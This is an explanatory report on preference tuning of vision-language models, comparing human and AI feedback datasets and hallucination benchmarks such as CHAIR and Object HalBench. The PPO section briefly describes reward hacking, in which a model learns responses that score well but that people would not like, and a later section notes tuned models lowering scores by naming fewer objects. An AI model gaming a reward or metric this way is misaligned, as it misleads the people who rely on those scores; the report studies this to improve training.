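# Comparing human feedback and AI feedback on vision-language hallucination benchmarks

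## What is preference tuning of a vision-language model?

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and writes text in reply, for example to caption a photograph or answer a question about a chart. Such models also describe things that are not in the image, an error called hallucination. Preference tuning is one method used to reduce it. Researchers collect pairs of responses to the same image, have people or another AI model mark the better response in each pair, and train the model to favour responses like those. Since 2023, research groups have tried both kinds of feedback and compared the resulting models on a handful of shared tests.

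### The model and its errors

Most vision-language models consist of a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins them (Vo, 2026, *From Pixels to Prompts*). *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, a simple open model of this kind, and much of the research on hallucination builds on it or its successors. LLaVA's encoder turns the image into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), each tied to a patch of the image. A single matrix then converts each vector to the format that the language model uses for words. The language model processes the converted vectors as if they were extra words in front of the question. It writes its reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the image, the question and the tokens already written.

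That dependence on earlier words is one cause of hallucination. The language model learned from text which words tend to go together, and those associations can outweigh the image. In *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) blurred an image of a knife and a plate with noise, but not so much that a person would fail to recognise it. When the model continued a sentence that began by mentioning the knife, "fork" became a more likely next word than "plate". In *Hallucination in Multimodal Foundation Models*, Guo, Lan and colleagues (2026) also attribute hallucination to the imperfect match between the encoder's output and the language model's representations, and to errors in the training data.

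In this report, a hallucination is a statement in the output that the image does not support. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs asleep to the left of a sofa, and the model writes, "Three dogs are sleeping to the right of a sofa, beside a red ball." The sentence reads well but contains three errors: an invented object (the ball), a wrong count ("three") and a wrong position ("right").

Invented objects are the most familiar kind of error, but they make up less than half of the errors people find. In *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), people corrected about 1,400 responses from an open model called Muffin. Of the corrections, 41.2% concerned objects, 20.3% positions and 16.5% numbers, and the rest concerned attributes, actions and miscellaneous errors. A test that checks only for objects would have missed most of these. Models have improved much since then, but *Humanity’s First Exam*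 (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from leading companies on questions that people find easy, and visual perception still accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

### Supervised instruction tuning

Before preference tuning, developers use example answers to teach the model to follow instructions. For LLaVA, Liu and colleagues did this in two stages. They first trained only the connecting matrix, on 595,000 images with short captions. Then they trained the matrix and the language model together on 158,000 examples of conversations, detailed descriptions and reasoning about images. Training raises the probability the model assigns to each next token in the example answer.

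The pictures for those 158,000 examples came from COCO, a large collection of photographs of everyday scenes. People have written several captions for each photograph and marked the objects in it that belong to any of 80 classes, such as dog, chair or suitcase. Research on hallucination widely uses COCO for both training and test images. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote the answers in LLaVA's examples from the captions and the coordinates of the marked objects, without seeing the photographs. Some of the answers therefore described things that were not there, and supervised training taught LLaVA to reproduce these errors.

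Even clean examples show the model what a good answer looks like without marking any tempting wrong answer as wrong. In the RLHF-V paper, Yu and colleagues attribute hallucination partly to this missing negative signal. Preference tuning supplies the signal, but *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference*, a survey of the field by Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), found that most vision-language models had still not gone beyond the supervised stage.

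### Preference pairs

Preference tuning trains a model on preference pairs. Each pair contains two responses to the same image and prompt, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. For the photograph of the dogs, the preferred response might be "Two dogs are asleep to the left of a sofa" and the rejected one might be the caption that mentions the ball.

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, were the first to apply such data to a vision-language model. They sampled pairs of responses from their own model and asked crowdworkers which had fewer hallucinations. When the workers saw no difference, they chose the more helpful response. Ten thousand judgements cost about $3,000. Later papers usually use the resulting model, LLaVA-RLHF, as the reference point for human feedback.

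There are two main ways to train on such pairs.

### The first route: a reward model and reinforcement learning

The older route begins with a second network, the reward model, which takes an image, a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Write $x$ for the image and prompt together, $y_w$ for the preferred response, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $r$ for the reward model's number. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

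$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability, according to a standard model of paired comparisons (the Bradley–Terry model), that the labeller prefers $y_w$. The loss is small when the preferred response gets a much higher number than the rejected one.

Reinforcement learning then tunes the vision-language model itself. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps each update small. Training aims to maximise the average reward minus a penalty. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the base model (the model before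 preference tuning).

The penalty is used because the reward model only approximates the labellers' preferences. During training, a model can learn to produce responses that score well but that people would not like, which is called reward hacking. Sun and colleagues ran into this early, when their reward model sometimes failed to detect hallucinations in the responses it scored. They gave the reward model extra facts, including the five human-written COCO captions of an image. They also added a length penalty because they had noticed that training made responses longer and that longer responses contained more hallucinations.

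### The second route: DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. They started from the same objective, reward minus penalty, whose best solution has a known form: the probability of a response equals its probability under the base model, multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, the formula expresses the reward through the two models' probabilities. The awkward rescaling term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is the DPO loss:

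$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w) - \beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \text{where}\quad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model under training gives to response $y$. Training changes $\theta$, the model's parameters.
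- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a frozen reference model gives to the same response. The reference is normally the base model.
- The fraction $\rho(y)$ therefore measures how much likelier response $y$ has become since training began.
- $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss ties the model to the reference. With a large $\beta$, a small shift in the probabilities is enough to satisfy it.
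- $\sigma$ and the logarithm turn the difference between the two terms into a penalty, which is large when the model ranks the pair the wrong way round.

At the start the two models are identical, so both fractions equal 1 and the loss for a pair is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the caption with two dogs and halves that of the caption with the ball, the difference inside the brackets rises to about 0.14 and the loss falls to about 0.63. As training continues to lower the loss, the pairs that the model still ranks wrongly change its parameters the most.

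The formula depends only on a difference between the two responses, so the loss can fall while the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one's likelihood falls faster. The formula also contains no information about why one response was preferred. RLHF-V makes this point by splitting the difference between two responses into the quality that the labeller cared about, shallow features that happen to go along with it, and random variation in wording. If the preferred responses in a dataset are usually shorter, or come from a model with a recognisable style, DPO will teach brevity or style along with accuracy.

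### Who or what supplies the preferences

The loss also has no term for the labeller, the person or model that supplies the preferences. The labeller affects training only through the pairs. Published pairs are of three broad kinds.

Human feedback consists of preferences or corrections from people, such as the crowdworkers' choices used to train LLaVA-RLHF. AI feedback consists of preferences, ratings or corrections from a model. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), for instance, uses a labeller model to check each claim in a response separately, then marks the response with fewer failed claims as preferred. Corrupted-response data pairs a good answer with a spoiled version marked as rejected. Zhou and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4V add fishing poles to a correct description of two men in a boat.

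Papers often classify corrupted-response data as AI feedback because a model writes the errors, but the two are worth distinguishing. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the original answer counts as preferred by default and GPT-4V only writes a worse one, so neither a person nor a model compares the two responses.

### The tests

Researchers then measure hallucination with a small set of benchmarks, several of which use COCO images.

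- CHAIR counts the objects in a caption that COCO's annotations for the image do not include.
- Object HalBench applies the same kind of count to detailed descriptions, with eight differently worded prompts.
- POPE consists of yes/no questions about whether an object is in the image.
- MMHal-Bench has 96 open-ended questions, and GPT-4 scores the answers.
- AMBER covers several types of hallucination with more than 15,000 items, in part through yes/no questions.
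- MHumanEval relies on people, who mark the hallucinations in a model's responses to 146 prompts.

Some papers also report object recall, the share of annotated objects that a caption mentions, because a model can avoid errors by mentioning fewer objects.

### Two different effects

Sorting models by labeller and comparing such scores is not enough to tell whether human or AI feedback works better, as the main results table in RLAIF-V shows. On Object HalBench, 38.1% of the descriptions from LLaVA-RLHF, which learned from human feedback, contain an invented object. The figure is 12.2% for RLHF-V, which learned from human corrections, and 10.5% for the smaller of the two RLAIF-V models, which learned from AI feedback. AI feedback therefore looks far better in a comparison with LLaVA-RLHF but only slightly better in a comparison with RLHF-V. The two models trained on human feedback differ from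 each other by 26 points, so something other than the labeller's identity must have a large effect on the scores.

Many differences between the three models could explain their results. They were built on different base models and trained on different images, prompts and numbers of pairs. LLaVA-RLHF used PPO, while the others used forms of DPO. Sun and colleagues also gave their reward model captions, penalised length and added more than 100,000 examples to the supervised stage, none of which is a human preference between two responses. The base model matters too. OmniLMM, the base of the larger RLAIF-V model, had a hallucination rate of 19.4% before any preference tuning, about half of LLaVA-RLHF's rate after it. In *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in the literature of the time. They could not tell whether datasets,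 base models or training methods had produced the reported gains, because all three varied at once.

The *labeller effect* is the difference in score that results from changing only who supplies the preferences, while keeping the base model, images, prompts, candidate responses, number of pairs, training method and test the same. The *package effect* is the difference in score between two complete training recipes, one using human labellers and the other a labeller model, which may also differ in other ways. Someone choosing a finished model to download can reasonably go by the package effect, but deciding whether to pay annotators or run a labeller model requires knowing the labeller effect, and the two effects can even have opposite signs.

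The question, then, is this: *with everything else held equal, does a vision-language model hallucinate less after training on human feedback or on AI feedback, and how much of the published difference in benchmark scores comes from something other than the labeller?*

When feedback is a choice between two existing responses, an experimenter can hold everything else equal by having people and a model label the same pairs, then training once on each set of labels. This is harder when feedback is a correction, because a person and a model rewriting the same faulty sentence would produce different preferred responses, each with its own wording and length. The training data then reflects both the labeller's judgement and the labeller's writing. An experimenter can match the human and model corrections on length or number of edits, but cannot fully separate the effect of judgement from that of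 writing.

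## How did the main studies make their preference data?

The two best-known human datasets contain different kinds of feedback. LLaVA-RLHF used people's choices between two responses, while RLHF-V used their corrections to a single response. The datasets that papers describe as AI feedback vary even more. In some, a model rates or corrects responses. In others, it adds errors to them or checks their claims one at a time, and sometimes the model isn't given the image. Each procedure leaves different patterns in the preference pairs, and a model can learn any of them during preference tuning.

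### Choices and corrections by people

Sun and colleagues held back 60,000 of LLaVA's training conversations from the supervised stage. For 10,000 of these, they sampled new versions of the last reply from their supervised model at a temperature of 0.7. Crowdworkers then compared two versions, judging them on hallucination first and on helpfulness if they tied. Some labels therefore reflect hallucination and others helpfulness, and because one reward model was trained on both, its score mixes the two.

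The crowdworkers' choices influenced the finished LLaVA-RLHF model only through that reward model. During PPO, the model answered prompts from a pool of 72,000: 50,000 from the remaining conversations, 12,000 multiple-choice questions and 10,000 yes/no questions. The reward model, rather than a person, scored these answers. To help it do so, it was given human annotations made earlier for other purposes, either the COCO captions or, for the multiple-choice questions, three written explanations of the correct answer. If a response mentions a surfboard and none of the five captions does, the reward model can give it a lower score. Where a question had a known answer, the model also received a penalty for a wrong choice.

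When Yu and colleagues designed RLHF-V, they had two objections to asking annotators to choose the better of two responses. Long responses tend to be right about some things and wrong about others, so annotators often disagree about which is better overall. Even a clear choice does not supply the right answer, such as the correct time when both responses misread a clock.

They therefore collected corrections. They gave Muffin prompts from an existing instruction dataset and GPT-4-written requests for image descriptions. Annotators rewrote the wrong segments of Muffin's responses and left the rest unchanged. The original became the rejected response and the corrected version the preferred one. Responses averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments, so the two responses in a pair share most of their text.

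The shared text is a nuisance for ordinary DPO, which gives every token equal weight. Shared words before the first correction cancel out of the loss, because they follow the same text in both responses. Later ones do not cancel completely, since the words before them differ. Yu and colleagues responded with a variant called dense DPO, which computes the log-probability of a response as

$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{y_i\in y_u}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})+\gamma\sum_{y_i\in y_c}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\Big],\qquad N=|y_u|+\gamma|y_c|.$$

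- $y_u$ is the set of unchanged tokens and $y_c$ the set of tokens in corrected segments. In the rejected response, $y_c$ holds the faulty words that the annotator replaced.
- $p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})$ is the probability of token $y_i$ given the image, the prompt and the tokens before it.
- $\gamma$ is the extra weight on corrected tokens. Yu and colleagues set it to 5.
- Dividing by $N$ turns the sum into a weighted average, which keeps longer responses from scoring higher.

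If a response has 80 tokens and 8 of them are in corrected segments, those 8 carry 10% of the total weight when all tokens are weighted equally. With $\gamma=5$, $N$ is $72+40=112$, and the 8 tokens carry 40/112 of the weight, or about 36%.

The weighting formula mattered less than the corrections. 57.5% of the model's MHumanEval responses contained a hallucination after ordinary DPO on the same data, compared with 55.5% with the weighting, a difference of about three responses out of 146.

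Yu and colleagues, from the same group, later examined the public version of the dataset for their RLAIF-V paper and found responses from a limited selection of models. This complicates reuse, since LLaVA-1.5 7B, which many later studies tune, was not among them.

### Ratings from GPT-4V

In *Silkie*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to compare responses, because paying people to do this on a very large scale is impractical. They gathered 80,258 instructions from nine sources, covering everyday conversation, text in images, medical pictures and other subjects. For each instruction, they collected responses from four models chosen at random from a pool of 12.

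GPT-4V then rated every response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethical considerations, and gave reasons. Li and colleagues averaged the three ratings. Four responses make six possible pairs, and they put each pair with unequal averages into a dataset called VLFeedback. They then trained Qwen-VL-Chat on it with DPO to produce Silkie.

Visual faithfulness makes up only a third of the average. Suppose one response gets 5 for helpfulness, 3 for faithfulness and 5 for ethics, and another gets 3, 4 and 5. The first has the higher average, 4.33 compared with 4.0, so DPO favours it even though it is less faithful. Li and colleagues also noticed that the faithfulness ratings were distributed much like the helpfulness ratings, and suggested that GPT-4V's helpfulness ratings had influenced its faithfulness ratings.

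GPT-4V was also one of the 12 models in the pool. It rated its own responses 4.70 on average, compared with 3.98 for the next-best model. It was probably the strongest model, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that its ratings may also be biased towards detailed responses and responses like its own. Four of the 12 models were drawn for each instruction, so GPT-4V's responses should appear for about a third of the instructions, and the preferred response in those cases will often be in its style.

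Li and colleagues ran two checks on whether Silkie had learned little more than that style from the pairs. They trained one model on pairs in which GPT-4V's response was always preferred and another on pairs in which the longest response was always preferred. These models scored 2.81 and 2.59 on MMHal-Bench, both below the base model's 2.89, whereas Silkie scored 3.02. The gaps are small for a test of 96 questions, but they suggest that the ratings contained information beyond which model wrote a response and how long it was.

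Estimates of the labels' quality depend on how it is measured. Three people compared the responses in 100 pairs, and their choices matched GPT-4V's 83.1% of the time on average. In the RLAIF-V paper, Yu and colleagues report 92.3% agreement for the same dataset, but they counted a pair as correct whenever evaluators found the preferred response at least as good as the other, so ties counted as correct.

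### Corrections by a model

A model can also correct hallucinations, as the RLHF-V annotators did. *Beyond Hallucinations* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of this kind called HA-DPO. It used 2,000 photographs from Visual Genome, a collection in which people have described many regions of each image. A vision-language model described each photograph in detail. GPT-4 then received this description and Visual Genome's human annotations, but not the photograph, and corrected whatever it judged to be a hallucination.

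This gave Zhao and colleagues pairs in which the preferred response sounded like GPT-4 and the rejected one sounded like the original model. When trained on these pairs, the model became less and less fluent, and eventually it repeated the same word or sentence. To fix this, they had GPT-4 rewrite both responses so that the accurate and inaccurate versions had the same style. Rewriting each description three times gave 6,000 pairs, and converting the descriptions into questions and answers added about 10,000 more.

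After the rewriting, neither response in a pair sounds like the model under training, so the pairs are far from *on-policy data*, meaning responses that the model produced or would be likely to produce. DPO can then waste training on wording that the model would never have used.

In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024) used the proprietary models only to train a cheaper replacement. Their method, HSA-DPO, has five steps.

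1. The model to be improved responds to requests for descriptions and to reasoning questions.
2. GPT-4 labels each sentence of the descriptions with the help of Visual Genome's annotations, and GPT-4V labels the reasoning answers from the images. A label records the type of any hallucination, its severity from 1 (minor) to 3 (major), and the reasons for both.
3. Xiao and colleagues train an open model, InternVL, to produce such labels. It becomes the detector.
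4. The detector labels further responses, and an open LLaVA model rewrites them according to the labels.
5. The original is the rejected response and the rewritten version is the preferred one.

Nearly all the benefit came from detection. When LLaVA rewrote responses without the detector's labels, 42.1% of the tuned model's descriptions on Object HalBench contained an invented object, compared with 46.3% for the base model. With the labels, the rate was 5.3%. LLaVA could evidently fix errors once they were labeled, but it was poor at finding them itself.

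GPT-4V was also not very good at identifying hallucinations. Xiao and colleagues had people label segments of responses and tested several models on them. After seeing two examples, GPT-4V caught 98.7% of the hallucinated segments, but only 59.7% of the segments it flagged were actually hallucinated. The detector caught 88.8%, and 87.8% of its flags were right. GPT-4V had helped label the detector's training data, but many of the labels drew on Visual Genome's human annotations, which is one likely reason the detector did better. The test also shows why a single figure for "agreement with people" is of little use in judging a labeller, since a model may be quite good at telling which of two responses is better but poor at identifying which sentence is wrong.

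HSA-DPO also changes the loss. In the notation of the DPO formula above, where $\rho(y)$ measures how much likelier a response has become since training began, the loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log\rho(y_w)-S\log\rho(y_l)]\big),$$

where $S$ is the average severity over all sentences of the rejected response. Ordinary DPO corresponds to $S=1$. A rejected response of five sentences with one major error has $S=3/5=0.6$, while one with a major error in every sentence has $S=3$, so the loss pushes harder against the second. The effect was modest here too. With ordinary DPO on the same pairs, the rate on Object HalBench was 6.7%, only 1.4 points higher.

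The method is attractive because it is cheap. Xiao and colleagues put the cost of 16,000 pairs at $600, compared with $1,600 for GPT-4V and $4,800 for human annotators.

### Good answers with added errors

The procedures described so far look for errors in responses that models wrote. For POVID, Zhou and colleagues instead added errors to existing answers. They took 17,000 examples from LLaVA's instruction-tuning data, treated the answers as preferred, and had GPT-4V write the rejected versions. In captions, GPT-4V added objects that often appear with the ones in the picture, altered the relationships between objects, or changed attributes such as colour. In reasoning answers, it altered the reasoning and changed the conclusion only if the altered reasoning required it.

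A second stage of training adds the model's own errors. The model receives a noisy copy of the image and the preferred answer up to some word, and the method records the model's most likely next word. The words recorded at every position together form another rejected response. Because each prediction follows the preferred text, most of the recorded words match it. They differ mainly where the noise makes the model rely on which words usually occur together, as when it predicts a fork after a knife although the image shows a plate. The method generates these words during training, so they reflect the model's current errors, whereas the errors GPT-4V writes are guesses about what a vision-language model might get wrong.

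POVID's preferred answers come from LLaVA's training data, and some of them contain hallucinations. The rejected answer is nearly always worse, but when the preferred answer also contains an error, training on the pair can make that error more likely while discouraging the one added to the rejected answer. Sun and colleagues used only the first question of each LLaVA conversation in PPO, so that errors in the earlier answers would not carry over.

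### Scores from the model's own probabilities

On-policy pairs avoid the problem of foreign wording, but something has to rank them. In *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models* (CSR), Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024) used the model itself for part of the ranking. The model writes several candidates for the first sentence of a response. CSR scores them, keeps some of the best and some of the worst, and has the model continue from each. The response with the highest total score becomes the preferred one, and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected one. After a round of DPO, the improved model repeats the process on the same prompts. Zhou and colleagues ran three rounds with about 13,000 prompts.

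The score of a sentence $s$ is

$$R(s)=\lambda R_I(s)+(1-\lambda)R_T(s).$$

$R_T$ is the probability that the model assigns to the sentence, which is the product of its token probabilities. On its own, $R_T$ would favour whatever the model already tends to write, including habitual hallucinations. $R_I$ measures how well the sentence fits the image. It uses CLIP, a model that represents images and texts as vectors, with similar vectors for an image and a text that fits it. $R_I$ is 100 times the cosine similarity of the two vectors, or zero if that is negative. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between $R_T$ and $R_I$.

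$R_T$ cannot exceed 1 and is tiny for a long sentence, while $R_I$ can reach 100, so CLIP dominates the score unless $\lambda$ is very small. A response's score is the sum of its sentence scores, which are never negative, so an extra sentence never lowers it. Other things equal, the preferred response will be the one with more sentences. The score also has no term that detects false statements, so a sentence that gives the wrong number of dogs may still score well for a picture of dogs.

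### Checking one claim at a time

RLAIF-V also ranks the model's own responses, but by looking for false statements. Yu and colleagues wanted to avoid both human annotators and proprietary models. Open models were poor at judging a long response as a whole, so the team divided the task into questions that those models could answer.

1. The model under training responds to the same prompt several times. Only the random seed changes, so the responses share a style and differ mainly in content.
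2. A small language model splits each response into separate factual claims and leaves out opinions. Yu and colleagues used Llama 3 8B for this, after training it on examples from the larger Llama 3 70B.
3. The small model turns each claim into a yes/no question.
4. An open vision-language model, the labeller, looks at the image and answers each question separately. The method records the probabilities of the two answers, $p_{yes}$ and $p_{no}$, and rejects the claim if $p_{no}>p_{yes}$.
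5. The score of the response is $S=-n_{rej}$, where $n_{rej}$ is the number of rejected claims.
6. Any two responses to a prompt with different scores can form a pair, and the one with the higher score is preferred. Yu and colleagues kept at most two random pairs per prompt.

Take again the photograph of two dogs asleep to the left of a sofa. Suppose that the model produces these two responses:

- Response A: "Two dogs are sleeping to the left of a sofa, beside a red ball."
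- Response B: "Three dogs are sleeping to the right of a sofa, beside a red ball."

Each contains four claims. With invented probabilities, the labeller's answers might look like this:

| Question | $p_{yes}$ | $p_{no}$ | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are there two dogs? | 0.91 | 0.07 | accepted | – |
| Are there three dogs? | 0.12 | 0.85 | – | rejected |
| Are the dogs sleeping? | 0.95 | 0.04 | accepted | accepted |
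| Are the dogs to the left of the sofa? | 0.74 | 0.22 | accepted | – |
| Are the dogs to the right of the sofa? | 0.35 | 0.61 | – | rejected |
| Is there a red ball? | 0.31 | 0.66 | rejected | rejected |

A scores −1 and B scores −3, so A is preferred, even though it also mentions a ball that isn't in the image. The model learns about the number and position of the dogs from this pair, but very little about the ball.

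The method tolerates some mistakes by the labeller. If it had wrongly accepted the ball, the scores would have been 0 and −2, and A would still have won. A mistake can reverse a close comparison only when it concerns a claim that just one response makes, because a mistake about a shared claim changes both scores equally.

True claims also add nothing to the score. A third response, "Two dogs are asleep," would score 0 and rank above A despite giving less detail. Yu and colleagues limited this effect by dropping pairs with very short preferred responses until the average length of the two sides differed by less than one word. They also tried scoring by the share of rejected claims, but counting them produced more accurate pairs.

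Splitting responses into claims greatly improved the feedback. When the labeller gave each whole response a single overall rating, evaluators agreed with 66.7% of the resulting pairs, and the tuned model described invented objects in 53.1% of its Object HalBench responses. With claim-by-claim checking, agreement rose to 96.7% and the hallucination rate fell to 20.6%. Yu and colleagues changed only how responses were evaluated, so the effectiveness of AI feedback can depend heavily on the question the labeller has to answer.

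They built two models this way. For the smaller model, LLaVA-1.5 7B wrote the responses and the much larger LLaVA-NeXT 34B checked the claims. For the larger model, OmniLMM 12B did both. Training took four rounds, each with 4,000 prompts and new responses from the latest version of the model. The new responses matter because a model learns little from preference pairs that show mistakes it no longer makes.

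### What the two labels cover

"Human feedback" therefore means at least two things, corrections to a response and choices between responses. In an experiment in the RLHF-V paper, 200 corrections reduced hallucination about as much as 2,200 choices from the LLaVA-RLHF data. "AI feedback" is an even looser term that can mean GPT-4V's general opinion of a response, GPT-4's edits based on a list of annotations, the tuned model's own probabilities, or an open model's answers to yes/no questions. Papers also disagree on where the term applies. The main results table in the RLAIF-V paper lists the feedback for HA-DPO and POVID as "Rule", although GPT-4 or GPT-4V wrote much of the text in both datasets.

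Some studies combine human and AI input. HA-DPO and HSA-DPO use AI feedback but also rely on annotations that people wrote for Visual Genome. LLaVA-RLHF uses human feedback, but a reward model scored the responses during PPO.

To compare human and AI labellers, it makes sense to match studies by form of feedback first. LLaVA-RLHF and RLAIF-V both rank responses from the model being trained, and RLHF-V and HSA-DPO both correct faulty responses. The studies within each pair still differ in base model and extra training, but comparing RLHF-V with Silkie adds another difference, because RLHF-V uses corrections and Silkie uses ratings. In the table below, "up to" marks the maximum number before ties or filters reduce it.

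| Data | Labeller | Form of feedback | Number of pairs | Who wrote the responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF | Crowdworkers | Ranking | 10,000 | The model under training, after its supervised stage |
| RLHF-V | Human annotators | Correction | About 1,400 | Muffin; annotators rewrote the wrong segments |
| VLFeedback (Silkie) | GPT-4V | Ranking, from ratings | Up to 6 for each of 80,258 prompts | 12 models, including GPT-4V |
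| HA-DPO | GPT-4 with human annotations | Correction | About 16,000 | A vision-language model; GPT-4 rewrote both sides |
| HSA-DPO | Detector trained on GPT-4 and GPT-4V labels | Correction | 16,000 in the cost estimate | The model under training; LLaVA rewrote the preferred side |
| POVID | None; the original answer wins by default | Corruption | 17,000, plus errors generated during training | Text-only GPT-4 (preferred); GPT-4V and the model under training (rejected) |
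| CSR | The model under training, with CLIP | Ranking, from scores | About 13,000 in each of three rounds | The model under training |
| RLAIF-V | LLaVA-NeXT 34B or OmniLMM 12B | Ranking, from rejected claims | Up to 8,000 in each of four rounds | The model under training |

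## How do CHAIR and related tests count invented objects?

Researchers often compare tuned models by counting the invented objects in their captions. The oldest test of this kind is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. They designed it for captioning models that wrote sentences of about nine words, but researchers now apply it to descriptions at least ten times as long. Two later tests, Object HalBench and AMBER, are based on adaptations of the same idea.

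### The two CHAIR rates

CHAIR gives two percentages, and lower is better for both:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{mentions of objects that are not in the image}}{\text{all mentions of objects}},\qquad \text{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{captions with at least one such mention}}{\text{all captions}}$$

"Objects" here means only the 80 classes that COCO's annotators marked. Rohrbach and colleagues' released script adds up the mentions in all captions before it divides, so a caption that names 20 objects has ten times as much weight in CHAIRi as a caption that names two. CHAIRs gives every caption equal weight, and it counts a caption with five invented objects the same as a caption with one.

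### From words to objects

The script matches words to objects in four steps, which Rohrbach and colleagues wrote as fixed rules.

1. It splits the caption into words and turns plurals into singulars.
2. It treats certain pairs of words as one, so that a "hot dog" does not count as a dog and a "baby bird" does not count as a person.
3. It looks up each word in a list of synonyms for the 80 classes. "Puppy" becomes dog, "sofa" becomes couch and "player" becomes person. Words that are not on the list drop out.
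4. It compares the remaining classes with the set of objects known to be in the image. Every mention of a class outside that set counts as a hallucination.

The set in the fourth step combines objects that human annotators outlined in the image with objects that people named in its reference captions. Each source misses some objects. COCO's annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables, whereas people who write captions call both "tables". Caption writers also leave out many objects they can see. When Rohrbach and colleagues used only one source, the rates went up because correct mentions counted as errors.

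The synonym list is coarse. It treats "goat" as a synonym for "sheep", so CHAIR doesn't count an error when a model calls a sheep a goat. The script also ignores context. The list includes "pitcher" as a word for a person, presumably because of baseball, so CHAIR counts a pitcher of water in a kitchen with no people as an invented person.

### A caption scored by hand

Suppose COCO's annotations for the earlier photograph of two dogs asleep to the left of a sofa contain three classes: dog, couch and book. A model writes, "Two dogs are sleeping to the right of a sofa, beside a red ball. The dogs are brown, and a lamp stands behind the sofa." The photograph shows no ball or lamp.

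| Word in the caption | COCO class | In the image? | Effect on CHAIRi |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | dog | yes | correct mention |
| sofa | couch | yes | correct mention |
| ball | sports ball | no | hallucinated mention |
| dogs | dog | yes | correct mention |
| lamp | none | no | ignored |
| sofa | couch | yes | correct mention |

One of the five mentions is a hallucination, so CHAIRi is 1/5, or 20%. The caption also counts as hallucinated in CHAIRs. The wrong position ("right") affects neither rate.

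The first sentence alone would have had a CHAIRi of 1/3, or 33%. The second sentence improved the score even though it added another invented object, the lamp. The lamp didn't count because it is not in any of the 80 classes, and the repeated mentions of the dogs and sofa enlarged the denominator.

Counting every mention of an object, rather than each object once per caption, can roughly halve the measured hallucination rate. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026) scored captions both ways and found a CHAIRi of 14.4% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, but a rate of 26.4% when each object counted only once, evidently because models repeat real objects more often than invented ones. For the RLAIF-V model, the two figures were 3.4% and 7.4%, so tuning cut the rate by roughly three quarters on either count.

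### Object recall

Object recall helps show whether a model lowered its CHAIR rates by naming fewer objects, as tuned models often do. The caption above mentions two of the three annotated classes, the dogs and the sofa but not the book, so its recall is 2/3. Rohrbach and colleagues recommended in 2018 that researchers also study missed objects, but they did not define a recall measure.

Some papers combine the two kinds of error in a single F1 score. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026), for example, takes the harmonic mean of object recall and $1-\text{CHAIR}_i$, which gives 73% for the caption above. The $\text{CHAIR}_i$ term counts repeated mentions, while recall counts distinct classes. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* counts distinct classes in both terms, which would give 67% for the same caption. F1 scores from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

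### Object HalBench

Yu and colleagues adapted CHAIR for their RLHF-V paper. Their version, Object HalBench, uses 300 random images from COCO's validation set and eight prompts. Most of the prompts ask for a thorough description, and one asks for the story the image seems to convey.

The main change is that the test uses ChatGPT to list the visible objects each response mentions, instead of matching words against a list. ChatGPT leaves out colours and other attributes, which should keep an "orange suitcase" from counting as a piece of fruit. Yu and colleagues report that ChatGPT found objects more accurately than exact matching did, but they give no figures. The test still counts only COCO's classes, so it would also miss the lamp, and its results now depend partly on which language model extracts the objects.

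Object HalBench also reports two rates. The mention-level rate corresponds to CHAIRi. The response-level rate resembles CHAIRs but excludes responses that mention no COCO object. CHAIRs counts these vague responses as successes. If 54 of 300 responses contain an invented object and 30 others name no COCO object, CHAIRs is 54/300, or 18%, while the response-level rate is 54/270, or 20%.

### AMBER's captioning measures

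Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, wanted images whose annotations models had not seen during training. They chose 1,004 from Unsplash, a site of free photographs, and COCO's 2014 test set, whose annotations are not public. Their annotators listed all visible objects, including background such as carpets and floors. The list has 337 classes, about four times as many as COCO's.

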